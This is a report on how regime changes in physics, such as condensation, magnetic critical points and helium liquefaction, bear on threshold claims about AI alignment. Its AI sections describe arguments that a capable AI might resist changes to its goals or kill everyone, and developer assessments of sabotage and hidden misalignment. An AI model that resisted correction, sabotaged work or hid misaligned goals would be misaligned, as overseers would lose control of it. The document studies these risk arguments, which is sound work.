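# Regime changes in physics and biology as precedents for threshold claims about AI

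## What a threshold claim says

A gram of steam at close to atmospheric pressure shrinks as it cools. Its volume is very nearly proportional to its absolute temperature, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. An experimenter who measured the volume at 300 °C and applied this gas law would predict the volume at 200 °C to within 0.3%. The error would be 0.6% at 150 °C and 1.3% at 100 °C. At 95 °C the prediction would be about 1,600 times too large, because the steam would have condensed into water.

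The last column below gives values at 0.10 megapascals from *Compressed Water and Superheated Steam*, a reference table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The middle column is the 300 °C volume scaled down in proportion to absolute temperature.

| Temperature | Volume the rule predicts (cm³ per gram) | Actual volume (cm³ per gram) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | (starting point) | 2,638.8 |
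| 200 °C | 2,178 | 2,172.4 |
| 150 °C | 1,948 | 1,936.7 |
| 100 °C | 1,718 | 1,695.9 |
| 95 °C | 1,695 | 1.04 |

A *regularity* is a pattern that holds across many observations, here the proportion between volume and temperature. A *regime* is the range of conditions in which a given regularity holds. The *control variable* is the quantity whose change takes a system out of the regime. For the steam it is temperature, and for a nuclear reactor it can be the size of the uranium pile. A *threshold claim* is a claim that a regularity seen on one side of some value of a variable fails on the other.

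Someone who makes a threshold claim, for example that the gas law will fail just below 100 °C, accepts all the measurements above 100 °C. The law holds there to within a percent or so, and a thousand more measurements in the same range would confirm it again. The claim is only that the pattern does not continue below 100 °C, so the grounds for it have to come from something other than these measurements.

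### Existence, location and what lies beyond

The weakest threshold claim is that a threshold exists somewhere along the control variable. A stronger claim gives its location. The strongest describes what happens beyond it. Each needs its own evidence, as the steam case makes clear, though people often conflate the three.

The first question is whether a threshold exists. An experimenter who has only the volumes from 300 °C down to 100 °C would see the error in the prediction grow as the steam cools. Engineers know this pattern well. According to *Representation of real fluids*, part of an online thermodynamics course from Mines Paris, the ideal gas equation needs reconsidering especially near the conditions where liquid and vapour coexist. The growing error therefore looks like a *precursor*, a measurable sign that a threshold is approaching, but mainly to people who have already seen steam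 condense. On its own, an error that rises from 0.3% to 1.3% shows only that the law is approximate. A gas that deviated more and more from the law without an abrupt change would produce the same figures, and water at very high pressure does deviate in this way.

The size of the error also doesn't show how far off the break is. At 0.10 megapascals, the error reaches 0.3% at 200 °C, a hundred degrees above the condensation point. At a tenth of that pressure, the same arithmetic on the NIST figures gives an error of 0.3% at 50 °C, only four degrees above the condensation point. An experimenter who had learned at the higher pressure that a 0.3% error meant condensation was far off would be badly wrong at the lower one.

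The threshold's location comes from a different kind of measurement. According to Thermopedia, an online encyclopaedia of thermodynamics, when a vapour is slowly compressed at constant temperature, its pressure rises until the first drop of liquid appears. The rest of the vapour then condenses at a constant pressure, the saturation pressure for that temperature. Experimenters measure this pressure directly with liquid and vapour together in the vessel, so they must already be at the threshold, though a theory of condensation can sometimes replace the measurement. The results also show that the threshold is a curve, so a claim that gives the temperature without the pressure is incomplete. Steam condenses at 45.806 °C at 0.01 megapascals, at 99.606 °C at 0.10 megapascals and at 111.349 °C at 0.15 megapascals.

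Knowing exactly where a threshold lies does not tell us how the system behaves beyond it. For example, raising the pressure on steam at 150 °C fifteenfold, from 0.01 to 0.15 megapascals, reduces its volume from 19,513 to 1,285.5 cubic centimetres per gram, or to about a fifteenth, as the gas laws require. The same rise in pressure barely compresses liquid water at 25 °C, whose volume falls from 1.00300 to 1.00294. When liquid water cools, it contracts until it is a few degrees above freezing, and then it begins to expand. Nobody could deduce either fact about the liquid from the boiling point or from how steam behaves. They would need to observe the liquid or have a theory that covers both phases.

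Evidence about what follows a change can also come before evidence about where the change occurs. Dew on a cold window shows that water vapour turns into a liquid, and roughly what the liquid is like, but not the temperature at which this happens. The steam case shows that good reasons for thinking a regularity will break somewhere do not by themselves support a particular number or a particular account of what follows.

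### Four things called a threshold

The word "threshold" covers several different situations, and arguments about AI move between them without notice.

A *jump* is a sudden change in the value of a measured quantity. At 99.606 °C and 0.10 megapascals, a gram of water occupies 1.043 cubic centimetres as liquid and 1,693.9 as vapour. A uniform sample at that pressure can't settle at a volume in between, so the vessel holds both liquid and vapour until one of them is gone.

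At a *kink*, a quantity changes continuously but its rate of change alters abruptly. When a piston slowly compresses vapour, for example, the pressure rises until the first drop of liquid forms and then stays level, so a graph of pressure against volume has a corner but no gap. The same event, condensation, appears as a jump when the experimenter cools the steam and records its volume. Whether a change counts as abrupt therefore depends partly on which quantity the observer plots, and a claim that something "changes suddenly" is hard to assess until its author names the quantity.

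A *crossover* is a change from one regime to another that is smooth at every point. Water also has a crossover. In a Purdue University chart of temperature against volume, the region where liquid and vapour coexist forms a dome that peaks at 373.946 °C and 220.64 bar (about 220 times atmospheric pressure). Water heated at a higher pressure than that goes from the density of a liquid to the density of a gas without boiling. Dense cold water and thin hot steam still behave very differently, so the two regimes are real, and the gas laws still fail in the dense one. But the failure doesn't begin at a particular temperature, so any single figure for the boundary is a convention, and careful people could choose different ones.

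In the fourth situation, only the *consequences of error* change. A climber may grip and step the same way all the way up, with the same chance of slipping on each move, but above a certain height a fall becomes fatal.

A prominent threshold claim about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they divide the future into a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when any attempt it made would succeed. The AI's goals need not change at the boundary. Engineers could lose the chance to learn from a failure even if the AI had the same flaw on both sides. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the boundary is sharp. They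 argue that AIs will pass through a long range of intermediate power in which people can observe and correct problems, which this report would call a crossover. Evidence that AI behaviour changes smoothly with capability would not settle the dispute, because it does not bear on how much harm a failure would do.

AI companies have made the word "threshold" common in another setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a "frontier AI safety framework" as a set of protocols in which a developer specifies the measures it will take when its systems reach predefined thresholds. People choose these thresholds to trigger a decision, usually before the point where they expect the consequences of error to become severe. A model can therefore cross one while its risks are still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed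 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous edition. A threshold of this kind can be sensible policy even if no natural regularity breaks down at that point.

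### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system has *alignment* if its aims and conduct are those its developers intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more widely, so that the relevant intentions and values may also be those of users, particular communities or society as a whole. Researchers can study the alignment of existing systems, but they would also like to draw conclusions about more capable systems, from which there is no evidence yet because they do not exist.

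Developers already extrapolate from earlier models to the ones that soon follow. Anthropic's case that its newer models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment rests partly on its experience with earlier ones. The same document lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A year before, Anthropic had judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the company argued this judgement would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Such a scope is an attempt to mark out a regime. There is less evidence for extrapolating further ahead, and the international report concludes that it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

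A threshold claim about alignment implies that evidence gathered only from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, however much of it there is and however good it looks. Soares makes a strong claim of this type, that at some point an AI's capabilities will generalise far beyond its training but its alignment will not. Critics reply that such a claim can shield any theory from evidence. Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none that anyone can test on earlier systems.

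The worry behind the reply is serious. People who expect disaster above the threshold and people who expect good behaviour on both sides make the same prediction for systems below it, so seeing those systems behave well doesn't show who is right. Anyone can defend a claim this way in any field. The inventor of a machine that fails to produce free energy can say that the effect appears only in machines larger than any yet built, and no test on a small machine will refute that.

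However, the claim that the gas law fails when steam condenses has the same form, and it is true. Anyone who rejected threshold claims for their form alone would have rejected this one along with the free-energy machine, as well as many other claims in physics and biology that turned out to be right. Threshold claims therefore have to be judged by the reasons for them. A *principled threshold claim* is supported by independent reasons to expect the break, so it does more than excuse a theory from present evidence.

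An experimenter can easily test a threshold claim about steam by letting the cylinder cool and looking. Some of the AI claims concern a boundary that, if the claims are correct, nobody should cross to find out. Scientists have faced versions of this problem before. They sometimes knew a good deal about a threshold before anyone reached it, and at other times were confident and wrong. This report asks what justified scientists in saying that a pattern would stop holding while it still held, and whether the people who make threshold claims about AI have the same justification. It compares the two using six tests drawn from the scientific cases, starting with the cases that explain condensation.

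## Phase transitions and critical points

ChemEd X's *Curie Point of Nickel* describes a demonstration in which a nickel sphere jumps to a nearby magnet at room temperature, loses this attraction when heated above 627 K (354 °C), and regains it as it cools. Physicists call the temperature at which such a material loses its magnetism the *critical temperature*, or Tc.

In one way, nickel is a better case than steam for studying what can justify a threshold claim. One can derive a threshold in a page of algebra from a simple model of how its atoms interact, and measurements of hot nickel also indicate where the threshold lies.

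### Why a magnet has a critical temperature

The simplest useful account, the Ising model, treats each atom as a small magnet, or *spin*, that points either up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so they tend to line up, while heat keeps flipping them at random. The magnetisation m is the fraction of spins pointing up minus the fraction pointing down. It is 1 if all the spins point up and 0 if they are evenly split. Magnetisation is this system's *order parameter*, a measurable quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other.

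A single spin in a magnetic field points along the field with probability proportional to eʰ and against it with probability proportional to e⁻ʰ, where h is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. Its average alignment is therefore (eʰ − e⁻ʰ)/(eʰ + e⁻ʰ), or tanh h. This is almost equal to h when the field is weak and levels off at 1 when the field is strong, because a spin can't be more than fully aligned.

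In a magnet, each spin's neighbours produce an effective field of their own, which fluctuates as they flip. The physicist Pierre Weiss ignored the fluctuations and used the average, a shortcut now called *mean-field theory*. With no outside field, the field on each spin is then proportional to m itself and equals m·Tc/T, where T is the temperature and Tc combines the strength of the coupling with the number of neighbours. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, sets out the derivation, which leads to one equation:

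m = tanh(m·Tc/T)

The magnetisation appears on both sides because the alignment of the spins creates the field that aligns them. One solution is always m = 0. To see when there are others, suppose that chance gives the spins an alignment of 0.01. At 1.1 times Tc, this produces a field of 0.0091, which can sustain an alignment of only 0.0091. The next round sustains only 0.0083, and the alignment dies away. At 0.9 times Tc, the same 0.01 produces a field of 0.0111 and so a larger alignment, which grows with each round until tanh levels off and the alignment settles at about 0.53. At 0.99 times Tc, it settles at about 0.17.

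A non-zero magnetisation is possible only below Tc, as a plot of tanh(m·Tc/T) against m shows. Solutions are the points where this curve meets the straight line of slope 1 through the origin. The curve leaves the origin with slope Tc/T and bends downwards. Above Tc, it starts below the line and never meets it again. Below Tc, it starts above the line and must cross it, because tanh never exceeds 1.

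Just below Tc, where m is small, tanh x is close to x − x³/3, and the equation reduces to m² ≈ 3(1 − T/Tc). The magnetisation therefore falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the critical temperature. The transition is called *continuous* because m does not jump, although its graph becomes infinitely steep as it reaches zero.

In 1937 Lev Landau obtained the same square root without modelling spins at all. He worked with the *free energy*, a quantity that combines energy with disorder and takes its lowest possible value when a system at a fixed temperature has settled. Up and down are equivalent in a magnet with no outside field, so the free energy can contain only even powers of m. Near the critical temperature the first two are enough:

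F = A(T − Tc)m² + Bm⁴

Here A and B are positive constants. Above Tc both terms are positive, so F has a single valley with its floor at m = 0. Below Tc the first term is negative, and m = 0 becomes the top of a low hill between two valleys, one for "up" and one for "down". The slope of F is zero at the valley floors, which gives m² = A(Tc − T)/(2B), the square-root law again. A cold magnet doesn't stay at m = 0, although that remains a solution of Weiss's equation, because a small disturbance sends it down one side of the hill or the other.

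Landau's derivation needs only a symmetry, a smooth free energy and a coefficient that changes sign, so it applies to many systems besides magnets. But it assumes the value of Tc rather than deriving it. The theory describes what a transition looks like if one occurs, and separate work has to show that the coefficient changes sign and at what temperature.

### Signs of the threshold from the hot side

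An experimenter can look for the critical temperature, Tc, of hot nickel without cooling the metal to it, by applying a weak field and measuring the *susceptibility*, the magnetisation per unit of field. In mean-field theory, a spin's neighbours multiply the response it would have alone by 1/(1 − Tc/T). This factor is 2 at twice the critical temperature, 11 at 1.1 times and 101 at 1.01 times.

The inverse of the susceptibility is easier to use because it falls in a straight line as the sample cools toward the threshold. According to DoITPoMS's *Curie-Weiss law*, the susceptibility above the critical temperature Tc is a constant divided by T − Tc, so its inverse is proportional to T − Tc and reaches zero at Tc. If a sample's inverse susceptibility falls from 30 units at 800 K to 20 units at 750 K, the line through the two points reaches zero at 650 K, which locates the threshold from two measurements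 made well above it.

Landau's valley explains why this works. As the temperature falls towards Tc, the floor of the valley at m = 0 gets flatter, because its curvature is proportional to T − Tc. On a flatter floor, the same push or random disturbance moves the system further, and the system takes longer to return. Rising susceptibility, larger fluctuations and slower recovery are therefore precursors with a common cause, and each should become more pronounced in a predictable way, which makes them a guide that the growing error in the gas law for steam was not.

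In many magnets, the inverse susceptibility close to Tc follows a power of T − Tc greater than 1, so the plot curves, and a straight line drawn from far above Tc reaches zero at a temperature somewhat too high. Experimenters correct for this by dividing the measured quantity by its rate of change with temperature, which gives a straight line whatever the power is. *Validating Mean Field Theory in a New Complex, Disordered High-Entropy Spinel Oxide* (2024) applied this method to a magnetic oxide. The inverse susceptibility above Tc gave a Tc of 293.08 ± 0.80 K, and the magnetisation below Tc gave 292.03 K. For another magnet, *Large magnetocaloric effect and 3D Ising critical behaviour in Gd₂Cu₂In* (2017) reports 93.54 K from above and 93.33 K from below. The experimenters already knew roughly where these transitions were and measured close to them, so the agreement is a check on the method,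 not a forecast.

### Where mean-field theory goes wrong

Mean-field theory predicts that near Tc the magnetisation varies as (Tc − T)^β, with the exponent β equal to 1/2. For most magnets this value is wrong. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals already knew of the problem in fluids, where the difference in density between liquid and vapour takes the place of magnetisation. His own theory gave 1/2, but he found that one third fitted Thomas Andrews's measurements well. Kadanoff says that hardly anyone pursued the discrepancy at the time, since no available theory gave any exponent other than 1/2.

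Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944, and in 1952 C. N. Yang published a calculation of its magnetisation that gives β = 1/8. The table compares mean-field values with values from the exact formula for a square grid, with each model at the same fraction of its own critical temperature.

| Temperature as a fraction of Tc | Magnetisation, mean-field | Magnetisation, exact (two dimensions) |
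|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.055 | 0.52 |

The two-dimensional magnet still has more than half of its full magnetisation at 0.1% below its critical temperature. An observer who had watched it warm to that point might well conclude that it was far from losing its magnetism.

Three-dimensional materials generally fall between these two cases. *Large magnetocaloric effect and 3D Ising critical behaviour in Gd₂Cu₂In* measured a β of 0.331, close to van der Waals's one third, and *Scaling Study and Thermodynamic Properties of the cubic Helimagnet FeGe* (2016) found about 0.368 for a compound of iron and germanium. The magnetic oxide's β was 0.502, so mean-field theory describes some real materials well.

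The theory fails in the others because it replaces each spin's few fluctuating neighbours with their average. This leaves out the large patches of spins that form near Tc, point the same way for a while and then dissolve. The typical size of these patches, called the *correlation length*, grows without limit as the temperature approaches Tc. In a fluid near its critical point, patches of higher and lower density grow to thousands of atoms wide, about the wavelength of light, and the clear fluid turns milky.

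Mean-field theory can also get the threshold wrong. It puts Tc about 76% above the exact value for spins on a square grid, and it predicts a threshold that does not exist for spins in a single line. At any temperature above absolute zero, heat breaks the line of aligned spins in places, and one break cuts off the spins on one side from those on the other. In two or more dimensions, there are many routes between distant spins, so the alignment can survive local breaks. Whether self-reinforcing alignment produces a threshold therefore depends on how the spins connect, even though the argument for one sounds equally convincing for the line and the grid.

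Rudolf Peierls and Robert Griffiths proved that the two-dimensional grid model of a magnet has a non-zero magnetisation at low enough temperatures. At high enough temperatures the magnetisation is exactly zero, so there must be a threshold somewhere in between, though this argument does not locate it. The argument depends on the magnetisation being exactly zero on one side, and a large difference between the two sides would not be enough. Kadanoff's extension of it to any two regions in which a material behaves in qualitatively different ways is therefore too broad, since water at high enough pressure has only a crossover between liquid and gas.

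Once the correlation length is far larger than the spacing between atoms, most details of the atoms no longer affect the exponents. The exponents then depend mainly on the symmetry of the order parameter and the number of dimensions, a result known as *universality*. Ordinary fluids and magnets whose spins point along a single axis belong to the same class, which is why an exponent of about one third was found both in Andrews's fluids and, more than a century later, in a magnet. Landau's theory correctly described the role of symmetry but missed that of dimension.

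Universality lets physicists apply an exponent from one material to another, but not a critical temperature. Nickel loses its magnetism at 627 K and Gd₂Cu₂In at about 93 K. Even the exponents need checking case by case. The Gd₂Cu₂In study assigns the material to the three-dimensional Ising class, but the measured susceptibility exponent is 1.034, much closer to the mean-field value of 1 than to the Ising value of about 1.24.

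### Transitions that give little warning

Freezing and boiling are *first-order* transitions, in which the order parameter jumps. Landau's approach covers them with a small change to the formula:

F = A(T − T₀)m² − Bm⁴ + Cm⁶

When the middle term is negative, two new valleys form away from m = 0 while the old valley is still there. They deepen as the temperature falls, and they become as deep as the old one when A(T − T₀) = B²/4C, which gives a transition temperature above T₀. The floor of the old valley is still curved at the transition, so the precursors have grown only to a limited extent. An experimenter who extrapolated the line of inverse susceptibility to zero would predict a transition at T₀, and would still expect some safe distance when the system had already reached the actual transition.

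The size of this mistake depends on the material. In some liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules begin to line up as the fluid cools, the jump is small and T₀ is just below the transition temperature, so the precursors are nearly as informative as in a magnet. In water the jump is large, and liquid water at 1 °C shows little sign that ice is about to become the stable form.

Water does not always freeze at 0 °C. Small, very clean drops can stay liquid to nearly −40 °C. Freezing starts with the formation of a small seed of ice, a process called *nucleation*. Creating the seed's surface takes energy in proportion to its area, while turning its interior into ice releases energy in proportion to its volume. A small seed has too much surface for its volume and melts again. Only a seed above a certain radius grows, roughly ten nanometres at −5 °C and about a quarter of that at −20 °C. Dust,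 a scratch on the container or a longer wait can all let water freeze at a higher temperature. The temperature at which a given sample freezes therefore depends partly on chance, even though physicists know precisely the temperature at which ice and water are in balance.

Reversing the change takes more than returning to the point where it happened. Water that froze at −10 °C does not melt again until 0 °C. This dependence on the direction of change is called *hysteresis*, and a cold magnet shows it too. Suppose the mean-field magnet is at 0.9 times Tc with its spins mostly up, and an experimenter applies a field pointing down. Even a weak field gives the "down" state the lower free energy, but the magnetisation falls only from 0.53 to 0.32 as h goes from zero to −0.024. It then jumps to −0.59, and it jumps back up only when h reaches +0.024. A real magnet usually flips sooner, when a patch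 of reversed spins forms and spreads.

A lack of precursors is therefore weak evidence that no threshold is near, unless there is reason to think the transition would be continuous. Predicting where a first-order transition will occur requires another source of information, usually a theory that describes both phases.

### The estimate of helium's critical temperature

Van der Waals had published such a theory for fluids in 1873. A perfect gas consists of molecules that take up no room and do not attract each other, so its pressure is p = NT/V for N molecules in a volume V, with temperature in units of energy. Van der Waals added two corrections:

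p = NT/(V − Nb) − a(N/V)²

In the van der Waals equation, the constant b accounts for the room each molecule takes up, and a for the attraction between molecules. In a thin gas, both cause only small deviations from the ideal gas law. The same constants also determine the critical temperature, above which no pressure will produce a separate liquid. The equation puts it at 8/27 of the Boyle temperature, a/b, at which the two corrections cancel in a thin gas. Careful measurements of the gas can therefore locate the critical temperature before anyone has reached it.

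By 1900 helium was the only known gas that nobody had liquefied. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, who ran a low-temperature laboratory in Leiden, needed to know helium's critical temperature before he built a machine to liquefy it. His method was to let compressed gas expand, which cools the gas only if it starts cold enough. The coldest starting point available was the freezing point of hydrogen, about 14 K. If helium's critical temperature was too low, the method would fail.

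The early estimates varied widely. *Little cup of helium, big science* (van Delft, 2008) reports that James Dewar in London and Karol Olszewski in Krakow each expanded helium suddenly and looked for a mist of droplets, but neither saw any. Kamerlingh Onnes based his first, low estimate on the observation that compressed helium gas sinks in liquid hydrogen. He then turned to *isotherms*, measurements of how pressure and volume vary together at a fixed temperature.

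| Year | Experimenter | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Dewar | No mist on expansion from 16 K | Critical temperature below 9 K |
| 1905 | Olszewski | No mist on expansion from a higher pressure | Boiling point below 2 K |
| 1906 | Kamerlingh Onnes | Helium gas sinks in liquid hydrogen | Critical temperature below 2 K |
| 1907 | Kamerlingh Onnes | Isotherms of helium gas | Critical temperature 5.3 K |

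The estimate of helium's critical temperature from the isotherms was within about 2% of the value now accepted, 5.2 K, even though it was a long extrapolation from gas no colder than 14 K. *Isotherms of monatomic substances and their binary mixtures* (Kamerlingh Onnes, 1908) reported further measurements at about 20 K and 14 K that supported the estimate. At 14 K the attraction between molecules clearly outweighed the effect of their volume, and at 20 K the two effects nearly balanced, as they do at a gas's Boyle temperature. If the Boyle temperature was near 20 K, van der Waals's equation alone would put the critical temperature at about 6 K. Kamerlingh Onnes could improve on this by using the law of corresponding states, van der Waals's finding that different gases behave alike once their temperatures and pressures are expressed as multiples of the critical values.

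Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied helium on 10 July 1908. *L'hélium liquide* (Kamerlingh Onnes, 1908), his note to the French Academy of Sciences that August, reported that he had expected a critical temperature of 5 to 6 K from the isotherms. The liquid boiled at about 4.5 K after corrections, and its density was 11 times that of the vapour, from which he deduced that the critical temperature was not much above 5 K. His Nobel lecture, *Investigations into the properties of substances at low temperatures* (Kamerlingh Onnes, 1913), gave 4.25 K for the boiling point and 5 K for the critical temperature.

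The theory behind this success was partly wrong. Van der Waals's equation gives the wrong exponent near the critical point, and his theory of mixtures had led Kamerlingh Onnes to an estimate below 2 K only a year before. The isotherms were better evidence because they gave a fairly direct measure of the forces between helium atoms, and because the law of corresponding states had already worked for other gases. Kamerlingh Onnes could also check the prediction independently by cooling the gas.

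Comparison with other substances had located one threshold for helium to within a few per cent, but the same reasoning was much less helpful in predicting whether it would freeze. In the 1908 note, Kamerlingh Onnes remarked that helium would freeze at around 1 K if it behaved like pentane, an ordinary hydrocarbon. By 1913 he had cooled it to about 1.15 K without obtaining a solid. Helium at normal pressure does not freeze at any temperature, because quantum motion keeps its atoms from settling into place.

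### Why an exact threshold needs infinitely many parts

Strictly speaking, no real magnet has an exact critical temperature. Physicists calculate the free energy by adding up one exponential term for each possible arrangement of the spins and taking the logarithm. A hundred spins have about 10³⁰ arrangements, which is still a finite number. A finite sum of smooth, positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, so a kink or a jump can appear only in the limit of infinitely many spins.

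Kadanoff relates that the audience at a van der Waals memorial meeting in 1937 could not agree on whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. Mean-field theory hides the difficulty because it gives a sharp transition even for a handful of spins, which Kadanoff calls a "grave failure" of the theory.

In a finite system, each sharp feature becomes rounded. Below Tc, the magnetisation of an infinite magnet jumps when the field h changes sign. A small magnet behaves more like a single large spin, which heat can flip as a whole, so its average magnetisation passes smoothly through zero. For 100 spins at 0.9 times Tc, the change is mostly complete once h reaches about 0.02 in either direction. For 10²⁰ spins, a tiny speck of metal, it is mostly complete by about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, a range far too narrow for any instrument to detect.

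The continuous transition is rounded in a similar way, because the correlation length cannot grow beyond the size of the sample. This spreads the transition over a temperature range of a few per cent of Tc in a three-dimensional block ten atoms across, but only around one part in a hundred billion in a block of metal a few millimetres, or ten million atoms, across.

Philosophers of physics disagree about how to interpret the infinite limit used to explain phase transitions. Robert Batterman argued in a 2005 paper on critical phenomena and breaking drops that the limit is indispensable, because the explanation depends on a singularity that an account confined to finite systems would lose. Kadanoff also holds that phase transitions belong strictly to infinite systems, and concludes that the concept is partly a product of human imagination, because it involves extending the behaviour of large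 bodies to a limit they never reach.

In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) accepts that physicists can deduce new behaviour by taking the limit, but denies that this makes the limit "physically real". He argues that a weaker but still vivid form of the behaviour already appears in finite systems. John Norton makes a related distinction between approximation and idealisation. A physicist can use the limiting value of a property to approximate a large magnet without supposing that an infinite magnet exists.

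Butterfield's second point matters most for judging threshold claims. The sphere really does drop away from the magnet when the nickel loses its magnetism, so the threshold can't be only an artefact of the limit. Batterman may still be right that the limit is needed to explain why such different materials share exponents. Neither side disputes the measurements, and both can accept that a few millimetres of nickel have a critical temperature sharper than anyone could measure.

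The sharpness of a transition does, however, depend on the number of parts and how they connect. A grid ten spins wide has no exact transition point, only a range over which its behaviour changes, and an observer could just as reasonably call the change a crossover. Anyone who describes a change in another system as a phase transition therefore needs to say what the parts are and show that the change becomes sharper as their number grows.

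## Anderson's argument that "more is different"

The best-known argument that large systems differ in kind from small ones grew out of the physics of phase transitions. Philip Anderson, who worked on magnets, superconductors and other solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made it in *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a four-page essay in *Science* based on a 1967 lecture. He was defending other sciences against the view that only the search for nature's basic laws counts as fundamental research. A leader in materials science had recently told a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics" that there were few or no such problems. Anderson did not offer the essay as a way to forecast anything.

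His argument has four steps:

1. Everything, living or not, obeys the same small set of basic laws.
2. Being able to reduce a phenomenon to those laws does not mean being able to start from the laws and reconstruct the phenomenon.
3. A large system can settle into a state that lacks the symmetry of the laws governing it.
4. Each level of organisation therefore needs concepts and laws of its own, and finding them is as fundamental as work on the level below.

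Anderson accepted reduction completely. He was interested in changes that happen while the basic laws stay the same, and he set aside cases where a new scale brings different laws into play, as when cosmologists need general relativity.

His main evidence that reconstruction is hard was superconductivity. According to *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), a biographical memoir, Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911, when he cooled mercury and its electrical resistance vanished at 4.2 K. Laboratories had been crossing this threshold for decades when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained the effect in 1957. By Anderson's reckoning, physicists had by then known all the basic laws they needed for 30 years.

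### From ammonia to crystals

The essay's first example of lost symmetry is ammonia, a molecule of four atoms. Chemists draw it as a pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom above a triangle of positively charged hydrogens, so one end should be more negative than the other. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because he was learning that no system in an unchanging state can have such a lopsided charge.

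The two accounts are compatible because the molecule doesn't stay in one pyramid. The nitrogen passes through the triangle by *tunnelling*, a quantum effect that lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, and this turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. The only unchanging state is an equal mixture of both pyramids, which has no negative end.

Anderson then moved to heavier molecules. He wrote that hydrogen phosphide flips at a tenth of ammonia's rate, and that nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate, though in theory it must. He thought it no longer made sense to expect a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms to flip at all. The sugar molecules that living things make all twist the same way, and they stay that way. Chemists who synthesise sugar near equilibrium get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules, so the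 population is still symmetric although each molecule is not. Even a whole crystal can have a positive and a negative end. The reversed state has the same energy, but the crystal would not reach it unaided in the age of the universe.

Although the essay is about "more", ammonia, hydrogen phosphide and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms. They differ in the mass that has to move and the barrier in its way. The tunnelling rate is roughly proportional to e⁻ˢ, where S increases with the mass and with the height and width of the barrier. The table starts from ammonia's rate and shows the effect of increasing S alone.

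| Increase in S | How often the molecule flips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 billion times a second |
| 20 | About 60 times a second |
| 30 | Once in 6 minutes |
| 40 | Once in 3 months |
| 65 | Once in 18 billion years |

The same formula holds in every row, and the rate falls smoothly throughout. An experimenter willing to wait an hour for a flip would conclude that flipping stops at an increase of about 32, and one who could wait ten billion years would say 64. The two ends of the table differ enormously, but the change between them is a crossover, and where to put the boundary depends on how long the observer is willing to wait.

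In Anderson's example of the atomic nucleus, the change is also gradual. Three or four particles whirling around each other have no definite shape, but a heavy nucleus can be shaped like a football. Physicists recognise this shape from the nucleus's spectrum, which resembles that of a large rotating body but is less clean. Anderson described such a nucleus as merely approaching the behaviour of a large object. He invoked mathematically sharp transitions only for crystals and other bulk matter.

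### Hard to derive, or impossible?

The claim that nobody can reconstruct large-scale behaviour from basic laws could mean that the derivation is too difficult in practice, or that it does not exist. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) takes the first reading, because Anderson fully accepted reduction. In *Is More Different?* (2006), Mainwood disagrees with most commentators and argues that Anderson and his followers were making a claim about the world as well as about how to do research. The physicist Steven Weinberg, Anderson's most famous opponent, held that the physics of the very small has a privileged place in scientific explanation.

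Butterfield argues that behaviour can be both new and derivable, though he finds that both sides assume it can't. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, or of smaller systems. He calls a theory reduced if it can be deduced from a more basic one. Magnetisation is an example of behaviour that is both new and derivable, since no single spin has a critical temperature, but a few lines of algebra from Weiss's equation give one.

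*More Really is Different* (2008) supports Anderson with a stricter result. It proves that many large-scale properties of infinite grids of Ising spins are undecidable, so no general procedure can calculate them from the interactions between spins. But the proof works by building computers out of spins, and it applies to a whole class of grids. A particular grid may still be solvable, as Onsager's was.

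Only the milder reading leaves room for principled threshold claims. If large-scale behaviour were impossible to derive from anything known at a smaller scale, nobody could have good theoretical reasons to expect a particular break before reaching it. A researcher who cites Anderson to show that big systems are unpredictable needs another basis for predicting what one will do.

Physicists can sometimes predict a threshold before anyone observes it. Around 1960, Anderson and others used the new theory of superconductivity to predict that helium-3, a rare form of helium, would flow without friction if it was cold enough. Experimenters found the effect in 1972, the year "More is different" was published, at about a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero. According to the memoir, the atoms paired up differently than Anderson's group had first proposed, and there were unexpectedly two frictionless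 phases. One of them matched a state that Anderson and Pierre Morel had described in 1961. The theorists were right that a threshold existed and partly right about how helium-3 would behave below it, because they already had the concept of paired particles from a different material.

### What the argument does not supply

Anderson's four steps contain no rule for where a change will occur, how sharp it will be or what will follow. They also do not imply that every property changes. In *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its individual parts lack. Mass, volume and charge are not emergent, because the system's total is the sum of its parts' values.

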